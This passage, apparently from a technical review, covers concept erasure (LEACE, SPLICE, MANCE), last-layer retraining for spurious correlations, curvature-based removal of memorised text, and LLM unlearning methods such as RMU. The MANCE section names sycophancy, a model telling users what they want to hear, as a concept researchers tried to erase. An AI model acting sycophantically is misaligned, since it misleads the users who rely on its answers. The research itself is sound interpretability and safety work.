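| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE produces the strongest reliance on factual gender in all three models, but it keeps that reliance closest to its original level only in Llama 3 8B. LEACE stays closer to the original in both Llama 2 models, so "preservation" does not accurately describe SPLICE's effect on them.

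The second constraint helps to explain the increase. It keeps the covariance between the representation and factual gender unchanged, whereas the regression measures the effect of factual gender with stereotype held constant. If professions with high factual scores also tend to have high stereotype scores, part of the original covariance came from stereotype. Once SPLICE removes that part, the coefficient on factual gender has to rise to keep the covariance unchanged. This could explain the Llama 2 results, but not the fall on Llama 3 8B.

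Stereotype also still had an effect after SPLICE. The odds ratios were about 0.8, where 1 would mean no effect, so the models leaned slightly against the stereotype.

The exaggeration is visible in an experiment on photographs of faces, in which the researchers removed smiling and preserved glasses in data where the two usually went together. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lighten it for people who did not.

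SPLICE also did well on a pronoun test, in which a model must work out which of two people "he" or "she" refers to. On two of three Llama models, it improved accuracy more than the other projections did, especially when the right answer went against a stereotype. It sometimes failed in a model's middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory that predicts when it will outperform LEACE.

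### Why correlation makes erasure costlier

When a task and a concept are correlated, their covariances with the representation tend to point in similar directions, so erasing the concept also removes much of the information about the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated this loss for a medical example in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, which would disclose past treatment. In their data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

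Suppose a linear score is D higher on average for images with pneumothorax than for images without it, whether or not there is a tube. The average score is then 0.77D higher for images with a tube, because 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so the eraser must lower the scores of images with a tube by 0.77D relative to the rest.

Before erasure, an image with both pneumothorax and a tube scored D higher than an image with neither. After erasure, it scores only 0.23D higher. The gap between an image with only pneumothorax and one with only a tube grows to 1.77D, but such pairs are much rarer. If the score originally ranked 90% of pairs correctly and its values are normally distributed, it now ranks about 62% of the common pairs and 99% of the rare ones correctly. This loss of accuracy applies to linear classifiers, while the information bound described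 earlier applies to every eraser that hides a concept completely.

By the same arithmetic, an eraser can't hide the tube both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. If the average score does not depend on the tube within either diagnosis, the overall averages for images with and without a tube differ by 0.77D. Global guardedness requires these averages to be equal, which is possible only if D is zero and the score carries no information about pneumothorax. SPLICE preserves the task signal by design, so whenever task and concept are correlated, it must leave the concept linearly detectable within at least one task group.

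After LEACE, the representations still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, but a hospital could easily miss this. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can already rank a random image with a tube above a random image without one about 89% of the time. An attacker who had only the representations did worse than that, so the release looked safe.

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes the difference in averages within each diagnosis, which means removing at most two directions. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use it to guess whether there is a tube, but a linear score for pneumothorax need not carry any further information about the tube. On the X-rays, the variant recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Across 85 pairs of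 attributes in face photographs, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated.

*Null It Out* had already moved in this direction in 2020. To remove gender from profession classifiers, it trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single randomly chosen profession. This target suits an owner who accepts that a person's profession gives some indication of their gender, but not one who wants the representation to give no indication at all.

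### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

None of these guarantees covers nonlinear classifiers. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a version of LEACE that uses each example's true concept label, and warns that it can give a nonlinear classifier more information about the concept while removing the information a linear classifier could use. In the earlier example, the label y alone identifies gender 80% of the time, but r = y − 0.6z always does.

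In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to remove nonlinear information without pushing representations to values the model would not normally produce. They assume that a model's representations of ordinary inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Edits that stay near this surface should damage other information less.

MANCE repeats four steps:

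1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept.
2. For each representation, find the direction in which that prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited representations, calculate the main directions in which they vary, and keep only the part of the edit that lies along those directions.
4. Make the edit, but move no further than a set fraction of the average distance to those neighbours.

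It retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose a weaker one.

The researchers measured leakage as the accuracy of a new neural network minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. They measured damage as the drop in accuracy on a control concept, and compared methods under the same limit on that drop. Their tests on text covered 13 language models and three concepts. They removed gender while keeping profession, safety while keeping helpfulness, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) while keeping the preferred answer.

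With at most one point of damage allowed, adding MANCE reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points for LEACE and from 15.2 to 1.8 points for INLP. These averages leave out cases that exceeded the damage limit, but adding MANCE did not increase the number of such cases for either method.

Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove. A combined version, MANCE++, also removes the largest difference in covariance between the two groups. It reduced gender to chance on only 3 of the 13 models with a one-point limit, and on 12 with a five-point limit. Obliviator, the nonlinear method of Akbari and colleagues, did not reduce gender to chance on any of the models under either limit. On photographs of faces, MANCE++ stayed within a three-point limit for all 40 attributes when the controls were weakly correlated with the target, and for 34 when they were strongly correlated.

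Avitan and colleagues tested whether the manifold was responsible by running a version that could edit in any direction. It left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often exceeded the damage limit. However, this version also used one step size for every example, while MANCE adapts the step to each one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of staying near the manifold from the effect of adaptive steps.

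The low leakage figures are also somewhat optimistic. For methods that work in rounds, the researchers chose the best round using the same test data they used to report the result. They tested for leakage with a small network, so a stronger classifier might recover more. Simai and colleagues similarly note that most nonlinear erasers offer limited guarantees that the concept is completely gone. The damage figures cover only the chosen control concepts, though this may not matter to an owner who cares mainly about profession.

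### Disentangling before erasing

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less damage when concepts were well separated in the original model. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to create that separation before erasing anything.

The researchers represent a model's concepts as a landscape. Each concept is a peak, and its height is how much better a linear classifier predicts that concept than a constant guess does. The pass between two peaks is higher when erasing one concept with LEACE does more harm to the prediction of the other. A persistence diagram, a standard tool from topology, records the heights of the peaks and passes. They then train a transformation of the representations to lower the pass between the task and the unwanted concept while keeping the task's peak, and afterward apply an ordinary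 eraser.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group. In every case where the concept was erased, a linear classifier recovered less than 10% of it on the researchers' adjusted scale.

| Data | No erasure | LEACE | Disentangling, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 57 | 14 | 74 |
| Biographies | 79 | 59 | 82 |
| Tweets labelled by dialect | 39 | 50 | 58 |
| Online comments | 53 | 53 | 61 |

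Disentangling before erasing raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 22 points across all seven erasers and four datasets. LEACE and SPLICE used alone scored the same on three of the datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth, as one would expect from Holstege and colleagues' theorem.

The arithmetic of the X-rays suggests why disentangling helps. Guardedness still shrinks the gap between an image with both features and an image with neither, but a smaller gap does little harm if there is little noise. The example r = y − 0.6z has no noise, so the sign of r always gives the right profession.

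The comparison is slightly uneven because the transformation learns from task labels, which LEACE never uses. Those labels may also explain why worst-group accuracy was higher than before any erasure. With one task and one unwanted concept, the landscape has only one pass, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the topology is necessary. The table measures only linear leakage, so the transformation could have moved some of the unwanted information into a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

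### Speech models, the best case for separation

Gender and profession are hard to separate partly because they are correlated in the data. A speaker's identity and the sounds of speech are much closer to independent, since almost everyone who speaks a language uses all of its sounds.

*Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) studies models that learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting the sound that comes next. These models produce a representation for every hundredth of a second. The researchers averaged the representations for each of 40 speakers and, separately, for each of 39 phones (individual speech sounds such as "s"). They then found the main directions along which each set of averages varied.

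In the largest model, the similarity between a leading speaker direction and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and reached at most 0.26, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. These low values are weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space would average about 0.1.

The intervention is much stronger evidence. After Liu and colleagues projected out all 40 speaker directions, the error of a linear classifier that identified speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error of one that identified phones barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Removing these directions also made sounds slightly easier to compare across speakers. In a test of whether two speakers' recordings of the same short sequence of sounds were closer to each other than to a different sequence, the error fell from 4.1% to 3.8%.

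Some speaker information remained, since the classifier still identified the right speaker about 18% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among the 40 speakers. Its accuracy was about 34% when the researchers learned the directions from 251 other people and applied them to these 40. They did not test nonlinear classifiers.

The earlier finding of right angles lacked a comparison with chance. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, a follow-up that examined six trained models and two untrained ones. They removed the speaker directions one at a time and recorded how much of the variation between phones was left. Their measure, cumulative residual variance, is the area under the resulting curve, so it gives more weight to the most important directions. All six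 trained models scored high. One untrained model scored much lower, because its two main speaker directions almost coincided with its two main phone directions. The other scored fairly high in its last layers, though still below the trained models, so a network's design can produce part of the separation before any training.

In every trained model, phone identification tended to be more accurate in layers where speaker and phone directions were closer to perpendicular, with correlations from 0.54 to 1.0. Accuracy was even more closely related to how evenly the phone averages were spread, with a correlation of 0.94 over all the models. Mohamed and colleagues found no relation between the angles and speaker identification accuracy in any single model, so nearly perpendicular directions don't guarantee that both kinds of information are easy to read.

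### Why time helps, and where it stops helping

Speech also has the advantage that the speaker stays the same throughout a recording while the sounds change many times a second. Averaging over several minutes of one person's speech cancels out most of the differences between sounds and leaves what is constant, including the voice. Liu and colleagues could therefore find the speaker directions without a transcript. A short biography gives no comparable way to average out the profession and keep the gender.

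*Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) approximates the representations of a recording as a product, X ≈ CS. The content matrix C has a row for each moment, and different speakers share it when they say the same thing. The speaker matrix S is fixed for each person. Because the researchers did not have recordings of everyone reading the same words, they matched each moment of one person's speech to the most similar moments in other people's.

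They then checked which acoustic properties each matrix carried. Loudness was mostly in the content matrix, where one dimension accounted for 72% of its variation. Gender appeared only in the speaker matrix. Both matrices carried spectral rolloff, which measures how much of the sound's energy is at high frequencies, and zero-crossing rate, which measures how often the sound wave changes sign. Both properties depend on which sound a person is making and on lasting conditions such as the microphone.

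Pitch was split more neatly, with a person's average pitch in the speaker matrix and its rise and fall in the content matrix. Changing the main speaker dimension moved the average pitch between about 100 and 250 Hz and also changed how male or female the voice sounded. Changing a content dimension moved pitch over a similar range without that effect, but altered the style of speaking. Anyone who wanted to remove "pitch" would have to decide which of these they meant. Removing only the speaker information would leave the rise and fall, which can also be characteristic of a person.

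The split also depends on how people collect the recordings. The speakers in these studies read aloud for long enough to produce a wide range of sounds. If one speaker read only telephone numbers, averaging that person's speech would mix the voice with the sounds of the digits, and projecting out that average would remove some of both.

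## Neurons, subnetworks and weight directions

Concept erasure removes directions from a network's activations. Other interventions change the network itself, by scaling a neuron's output, switching off a group of neurons or deleting part of a weight matrix. Such an edit preserves the core information only if the network uses parts other than the edited ones for it.

### Retraining only the last layer

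An image classifier usually ends with a layer that scores each class by taking a weighted sum of a few hundred numbers computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed retraining only that last layer, a method called deep feature reweighting.

For the bird photographs, the method first trains a classifier as usual, on data in which most waterbirds are in front of water. It then freezes every layer except the last and trains a new last layer on a small set in which each kind of bird appears equally often against each background. The background doesn't predict the bird in this set, so giving weight to features that track the background doesn't help the new layer classify birds. The method did as well as the best existing ones on the standard tests.

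Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned the core features and the last layer can separate them from the spurious ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this as the assumption that ordinary training learns features "well and independently".

A new last layer can ignore incidental detail even if every neuron mixes it with the core feature. Let b stand for the bird and w for the water, and suppose one neuron outputs b + w and another outputs b − w. Adding them gives 2b, which doesn't depend on the water. If b + w is the only output available, no choice of weights can remove the water and keep the bird.

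Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, so its input may also lack the core features. Retraining a classifier on features selected from every layer significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group.

### A network that splits in two

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, note that the assumption behind last-layer retraining lacks a theoretical justification. They study training on a problem simple enough to analyse. Each example is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR. Neither of these entries predicts the label by itself. The third entry is spurious and equals the label in all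 but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are random.

They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions become rare enough as d grows, the network ends up relying entirely on that entry. Its accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the third entry predicts the label and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data that it would have learned XOR if the third entry had been random. Such a network would contain little core information for a retrained last layer to use.

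The outcome changes when exceptions stay reasonably common. The spurious feature grows until the network gives the label it suggests a probability of about 1 − λ. At that point, the errors on the exceptions counteract further growth as strongly as the other examples drive it. In simulations with 100 entries and ten neurons, several neurons then began to learn XOR. The neurons ended up in two groups, one with large weights on the core feature and small weights on the spurious one, and the other with the reverse. The core group was larger when exceptions were more common.

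Here, core and spurious information really do use disjoint components, although the evidence is a simulation and not a proof. The split also depends heavily on the exceptions. In a simplified version with one neuron, the core feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so growth is more than four times slower at 1%.

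The network began learning both features early in training, though the spurious one grew more at first. Training therefore did not divide neatly into a spurious phase and a core phase, and the network retained the spurious feature after learning the core one. Some methods for reducing bias assume that whatever a network learns quickly is spurious, so they could also act on core information.

### Four neurons out of 32

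In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) assume in their theory that core and spurious features have disjoint subnetworks. They looked for these subnetworks in a network trained to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training data, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green.

After ordinary training, the researchers froze all but the last layer and refitted that layer twice, once to predict the digit group and once to predict the colour. A penalty on weight size drove most of the layer's weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit classifier used three and the colour classifier used one other.

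The penalty weakens this evidence because it favours using the fewest neurons that can predict the feature. If ten neurons carried colour, the classifier might still keep only one. The experiment shows that each feature can be read from neurons the other classifier doesn't use. The three neurons used to classify the digit could still carry some colour information, and so could the 28 that neither classifier used. A more direct test would be to switch off the colour neuron and check whether the original network still relied on colour.

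Training settings also affect how a network divides its features. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates made networks rely more on core features. These networks also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed neurons. A map of one network's neurons may therefore be wrong for another network trained on the same data with different settings.

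### Separate positions, shared neurons

In a convolutional network, each filter in the last convolutional layer responds at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. Many such networks then average each grid into a single number. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) found that this averaging mixes information that the network had kept separate.

The researchers' main test images joined a photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, and the digit usually agreed with it. The researchers swapped one half of an image for the same half of another and measured how much the network's activations changed. A score of 100% means that only the photograph affected the activations, and 0% means that only the digit did. Whole feature maps scored about 50%, but single positions within them often scored close to 0% or 100%.

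Suppose a filter's response is 4 where the photograph is and 2 where the digit is, so the average is 3. Another image with responses of 2 and 4 has the same average, so no later layer can tell the two images apart using this filter alone.

After ordinary training, the network's predictions scored 69.9%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 81.6%, and also retraining the final convolutional layer raised it to 85.7%. Chew and Wang then replaced the plain average with an attention module, which weights the average differently for each image. After they retrained this module and the last layer on the same balanced data, the score was 95.2%, close to the 95.6% of a network trained without misleading digits. When they trained the module to predict the digit instead, the score was 6.1%, so the feature maps already contained both kinds of information in a form that the module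 could select.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. On images where the digit was misleading, accuracy was 67.5% after ordinary training, 75.6% after last-layer retraining and 79.0% with the attention module. On the bird photographs, the figures were 67.4%, 73.3% and 74.6%, and a method that trained the whole network using group labels reached 76.7%. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, the attention module did no better than last-layer retraining.

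Core and spurious information looked entangled when only neurons were examined, but largely separate when positions were examined. Examining positions is useful only if the network still has them when the intervention is made, and if the two kinds of information are in different parts of the picture.

### Neurons with overlapping ranges

A neuron that responds to two concepts might still respond to each with a different strength. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, recorded the activations of two language models on texts from different categories, such as news topics and emotions. The activation ranges for different categories were clearly separate in some neurons, overlapped almost completely in others, and partly overlapped in the rest.

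The researchers scored each neuron from 0, when its activations have the same distribution for every category, to 1, when the distributions never overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons averaged 0.37 for news topics and 0.32 for emotions, while the features of a large sparse autoencoder averaged 0.71 and 0.45. The autoencoder reduced the overlap, but much of it remained, especially for emotions. The scores may also somewhat overstate the improvement, because a feature that responded to only one category scored 1, and a rarely active feature could do that by chance.

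If two concepts share a neuron, setting it to zero affects both. The researchers instead estimate how likely it is that a given activation came from the target concept, and shrink the activation by that proportion. Suppose the two concepts are sport and business, sport is the target, and a certain activation value is four times as common in texts about sport as in texts about business. The probability that the activation came from sport is then 80%, so the method keeps 20% of it.

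Partial suppression of this kind usually removed the target with less harm to other concepts than zeroing did. Working on autoencoder features instead of neurons made partial suppression more precise in 38 of 40 comparisons, but made zeroing more precise in only 19. A cleaner set of components thus helps little if they are then zeroed. If two concepts produce the same activation in a neuron, no rule based on that neuron can affect one and spare the other.

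### Why memorised text looks sharp alone and flat on average

All these methods need labelled examples of what to keep or remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire looked instead for a general sign of memorisation in a model's weights.

The sign they used is curvature. A model's loss measures its error. Near the end of training, moving the weights a small distance t in some direction raises the loss by roughly ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. A small change therefore raises the loss a lot when the curvature is high and very little when it is low.

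Earlier studies measured the curvature of the loss one example at a time and found that it was high for memorised examples, meaning that a slight change to the right weights can make a model lose a passage it has stored exactly. When Merullo and colleagues averaged over many examples, memorisation was instead associated with low curvature.

Suppose a model has memorised one of its 10,000 training texts. One direction in its weights matters only for that text, with a curvature of 100 for it and 0 for all the others, so its average curvature is 0.01. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. The first direction has 100 times the curvature of the second on the memorised text, but only a hundredth of it on average. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove recitation and spare the abilities that many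 texts share.

### From curvature to an edit

Nobody can compute the full curvature of a large model. A 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix has a million weights, so a table with one entry for every pair would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two tables of a million entries each.

Let a be the list of numbers entering the matrix, and let g be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number leaving it. K-FAC estimates the curvature as

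F ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. E means an average over the data, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. K-FAC simplifies F by ignoring interactions between layers and by treating each layer's inputs as independent of the gradients (*AI Engram*, 2026).

The edit has four steps:

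1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model, and record a and g at each matrix to be edited.
2. Compute A and G, and find their eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs and gradients vary. Call them vⱼ for A and uᵢ for G. Their eigenvalues, μⱼ and λᵢ, give the amount of variation along each.
3. Rewrite the weight matrix W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ.
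4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A share of 60% keeps only the first component and deletes the other three.

The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They edited two matrices in each of three layers and kept 60% of the curvature. The edit needs no list of texts to forget, although they used some memorised passages to choose the layers and how much curvature to keep.

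They had already checked whether the flat components respond more to memorised text. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Both groups respond to both kinds of text, so the edit relies on a difference in degree.

### How much recitation the edit removed

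The researchers prompted the model with 64-token excerpts from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations. They measured general damage by perplexity on other text, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well.

| Method | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
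|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Removing small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that uses a forget set to choose which weights to switch off. Its forget set contained passages of training text but no quotations, and it left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed most of them, even though they weren't listed as targets for it either. This is good evidence that many memorised texts depend on the same region of the weights.

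The last row weakens the case for curvature in particular, because deleting the components with the smallest singular values worked almost as well as the curvature edit. Singular values rank the components of a matrix by how much each contributes to it, without using any data. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with one billion weights, where it left 27.7% of quotations, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit, at a similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the rankings by curvature and by singular value may partly coincide.

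The edit also made the model worse at predicting text in general, raising perplexity by a fifth. Changing the position of the prompts recovered some of the memorised text, and the average length of the model's exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The researchers do not claim to have removed the memories fully, and expect that some could return after further training.

The results were cleaner in an image classifier that the researchers had trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. After the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A random wrong label is incidental to any sensible task, so there was nothing in it to preserve, whereas most of what a language model memorises is more useful.

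### Abilities along a range

The researchers then gave the edited language model a wide range of tests. The table shows how much of the original score it kept.

| Ability | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

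In one math word problem from the GSM8K test, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added all three numbers to get 260. The edited model wrote the same reasoning steps in the same words but got the final sum wrong, giving 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

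The change in accuracy also varied with the type of fact. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies, which were among the rarest facts tested, fell by 78% relative to the original model.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised particular sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Their results can't distinguish the two. Exact answers may also be fragile, so that any damage to a model would hurt them first. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found that arithmetic uses the flat components more than ordinary text does.

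Whichever explanation is right, curvature ranks components by how widely the model uses them across its data. Separating core from incidental information requires ranking them by whether they are needed for the task. A random label ranks low either way, because it is rare and useless. But curvature also ranks rare facts and arithmetic low, and these may be what a user is asking for. An owner who needs a model for logic puzzles could treat everything below the cut-off as incidental, but an accountant could not, because accounting requires arithmetic.

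The result also bears on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion of removing some of a model's knowledge to leave a "cognitive core". Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* cites this idea but describes its own edit as potentially heavy-handed, and suggests that useful abilities such as arithmetic might be trained back in afterwards. Until someone does this and tests for recitation again, it is unclear whether a model can regain those abilities without also regaining its ability to recite memorized text.

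### Exact tests on smaller models

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the edit on networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping the 45 most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff preserved one without the other.

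The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, the most curved directions across the whole network favoured the true labels. This separation broke down once they included the wrongly labelled photographs, although some individual layers still showed it. To get the clearest separation, a model's owner would therefore need to know which examples are free of memorised errors, which is part of what the owner might hope to find out.

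Their measurements only partly support the idea that each memory has its own flat direction. The noise images contributed mostly to flat directions, but the wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature. The noise images also shared directions with one another. Removing the nine directions to which a single noise image was most sensitive lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%.

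Unlearning requires an owner to choose which examples the model forgets, but Bernstein and colleagues stress that keeping the most curved directions does not allow this. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in diffusion models, which generate images. Curvature tracks how much such a model has memorised overall, but cannot show how often it copies a particular image.

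The effect of an intervention also depends on the kind of component it targets. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a fixed set of regression problems until the networks had memorised the set and become worse at new problems. Removing flat directions from a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network recovered about half of the lost ability, but doing the same to the attention layer beside it made performance worse. Attention may still contribute to memorisation in other models, since *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses word-for-word recitation in language models.

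### Useful features that look like noise

Bernstein and colleagues also worked out the trade-off in a linear model. Each of n training examples has r informative numbers and d random ones with a variance of 1, which they call a barcode. The barcode says nothing about the true label, but the model can use it to fit labels that are wrong. Deleting the barcode's weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

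σ²d/(n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, added up over all outputs. If n − r is 1,000 and d is 250, the saving is about a third of σ².

This calculation assumes that the owner knows which numbers are the barcode. An owner who has to find them by ranking directions will lose any informative number whose variance is below

1 + √(d/(n − r)),

because it becomes indistinguishable from the random ones. In the example, the threshold is 1.5. An informative number with a variance of 1.4 would go with the barcode, even though it varies more than any barcode number does. When few labels are wrong, deleting nothing gives the best predictions. When many are, the best choice is to delete some directions and accept the loss of some useful information.

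Rare facts in a language model may similarly be too weak in the average to stand out from memorised text. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine new edits to low-curvature directions, with the aim of preserving a model's existing abilities. But arithmetic and rare facts depended on such directions in OLMo-2, so editing them could damage those abilities. Anyone using this kind of method should test arithmetic and rare facts separately and not rely on average scores.

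## Unlearning one body of knowledge and keeping the rest

The curvature edit removes memorised text in general, but an owner often has to remove something in particular, such as one person's phone number or a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the goal of unlearning as

minimise −L_f(θ) + λL_r(θ).

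Here θ is the model's weights, L_f is its error on the forget set, and L_r is its error on the retain set. Training raises L_f while keeping L_r low, and λ sets how much L_r counts.

Training a model to raise its loss on unwanted text has no natural stopping point. If a model gives a phone number a probability of 0.5, its loss on that number, −ln p, is 0.69. The loss is 3.0 at a probability of 0.05 and 7.6 at 0.0005, and it can keep growing long after the model has stopped producing the number. Li and colleagues note that simply training a model to raise this loss often leaves it writing uniform, low-quality text. Some later methods therefore set a forgetting goal that training can reach.

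### How RMU works

RMU, a 2024 method for removing hazardous knowledge, defines its training goal on the model's internal activations. The developer picks a layer and a fixed random vector u. On every token of the forget text, training pushes the layer's activations towards c·u, where c is a constant that sets the vector's size. On the retain text, training penalises the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the text is about the hazardous subject, and roughly their usual input otherwise.

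Overlap causes trouble for this scheme. Suppose that a passage on weapons and a passage on medicine produce the same activation vector v. The layer can output only one vector h for both, and the h that minimises

|h − cu|² + λ|h − v|²

is (cu + λv)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is halfway between the noise and the original, so the weapons knowledge is only partly scrambled and the medical knowledge is damaged. If the two passages produce different vectors, training can send one to the noise and leave the other alone.

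This calculation does not depend on which weights store the weapons knowledge. Where a fact is stored does not determine how much it shares with other facts. A fact could be stored in a few known weights that also support a hundred others, or it could be spread across the network and share almost nothing with other facts.

### Whether finding the right weights helps

Doubts about whether locating knowledge in a model helps to change it began with model editing, which replaces one fact with another. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, which disrupts a model's computation and restores one part at a time to see which parts bring a fact back. They compared the traces with the success of edits at different layers and found that the traces were not useful for choosing which layer to edit. In 2025, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues tested unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*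 by varying which weights the method could change. They found that effective unlearning did not depend on changing one particular set of weights.

These results could mean that the localisation methods identified the wrong place, or that edits in many places, including ones that do not store the fact, can change a model's answer. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to know where the fact is stored. Treating one localisation method's output as the truth would be circular, since it would only test whether other methods agree with it.

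Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the circularity by choosing where the model would store the facts before it learned them. They continued training two OLMo language models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture that included text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

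The researchers then applied three existing unlearning methods and measured how well the changes to the weights identified those belonging to the forget groups. They scored this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, using whichever measure of change gave each method its best score. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest, at 0.515. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a simple method allowed to change only the forget groups' weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex restrict their edits to parts of the model that a search has marked as relevant, but they scored no higher than SimNPO and suppressed the addresses less well.

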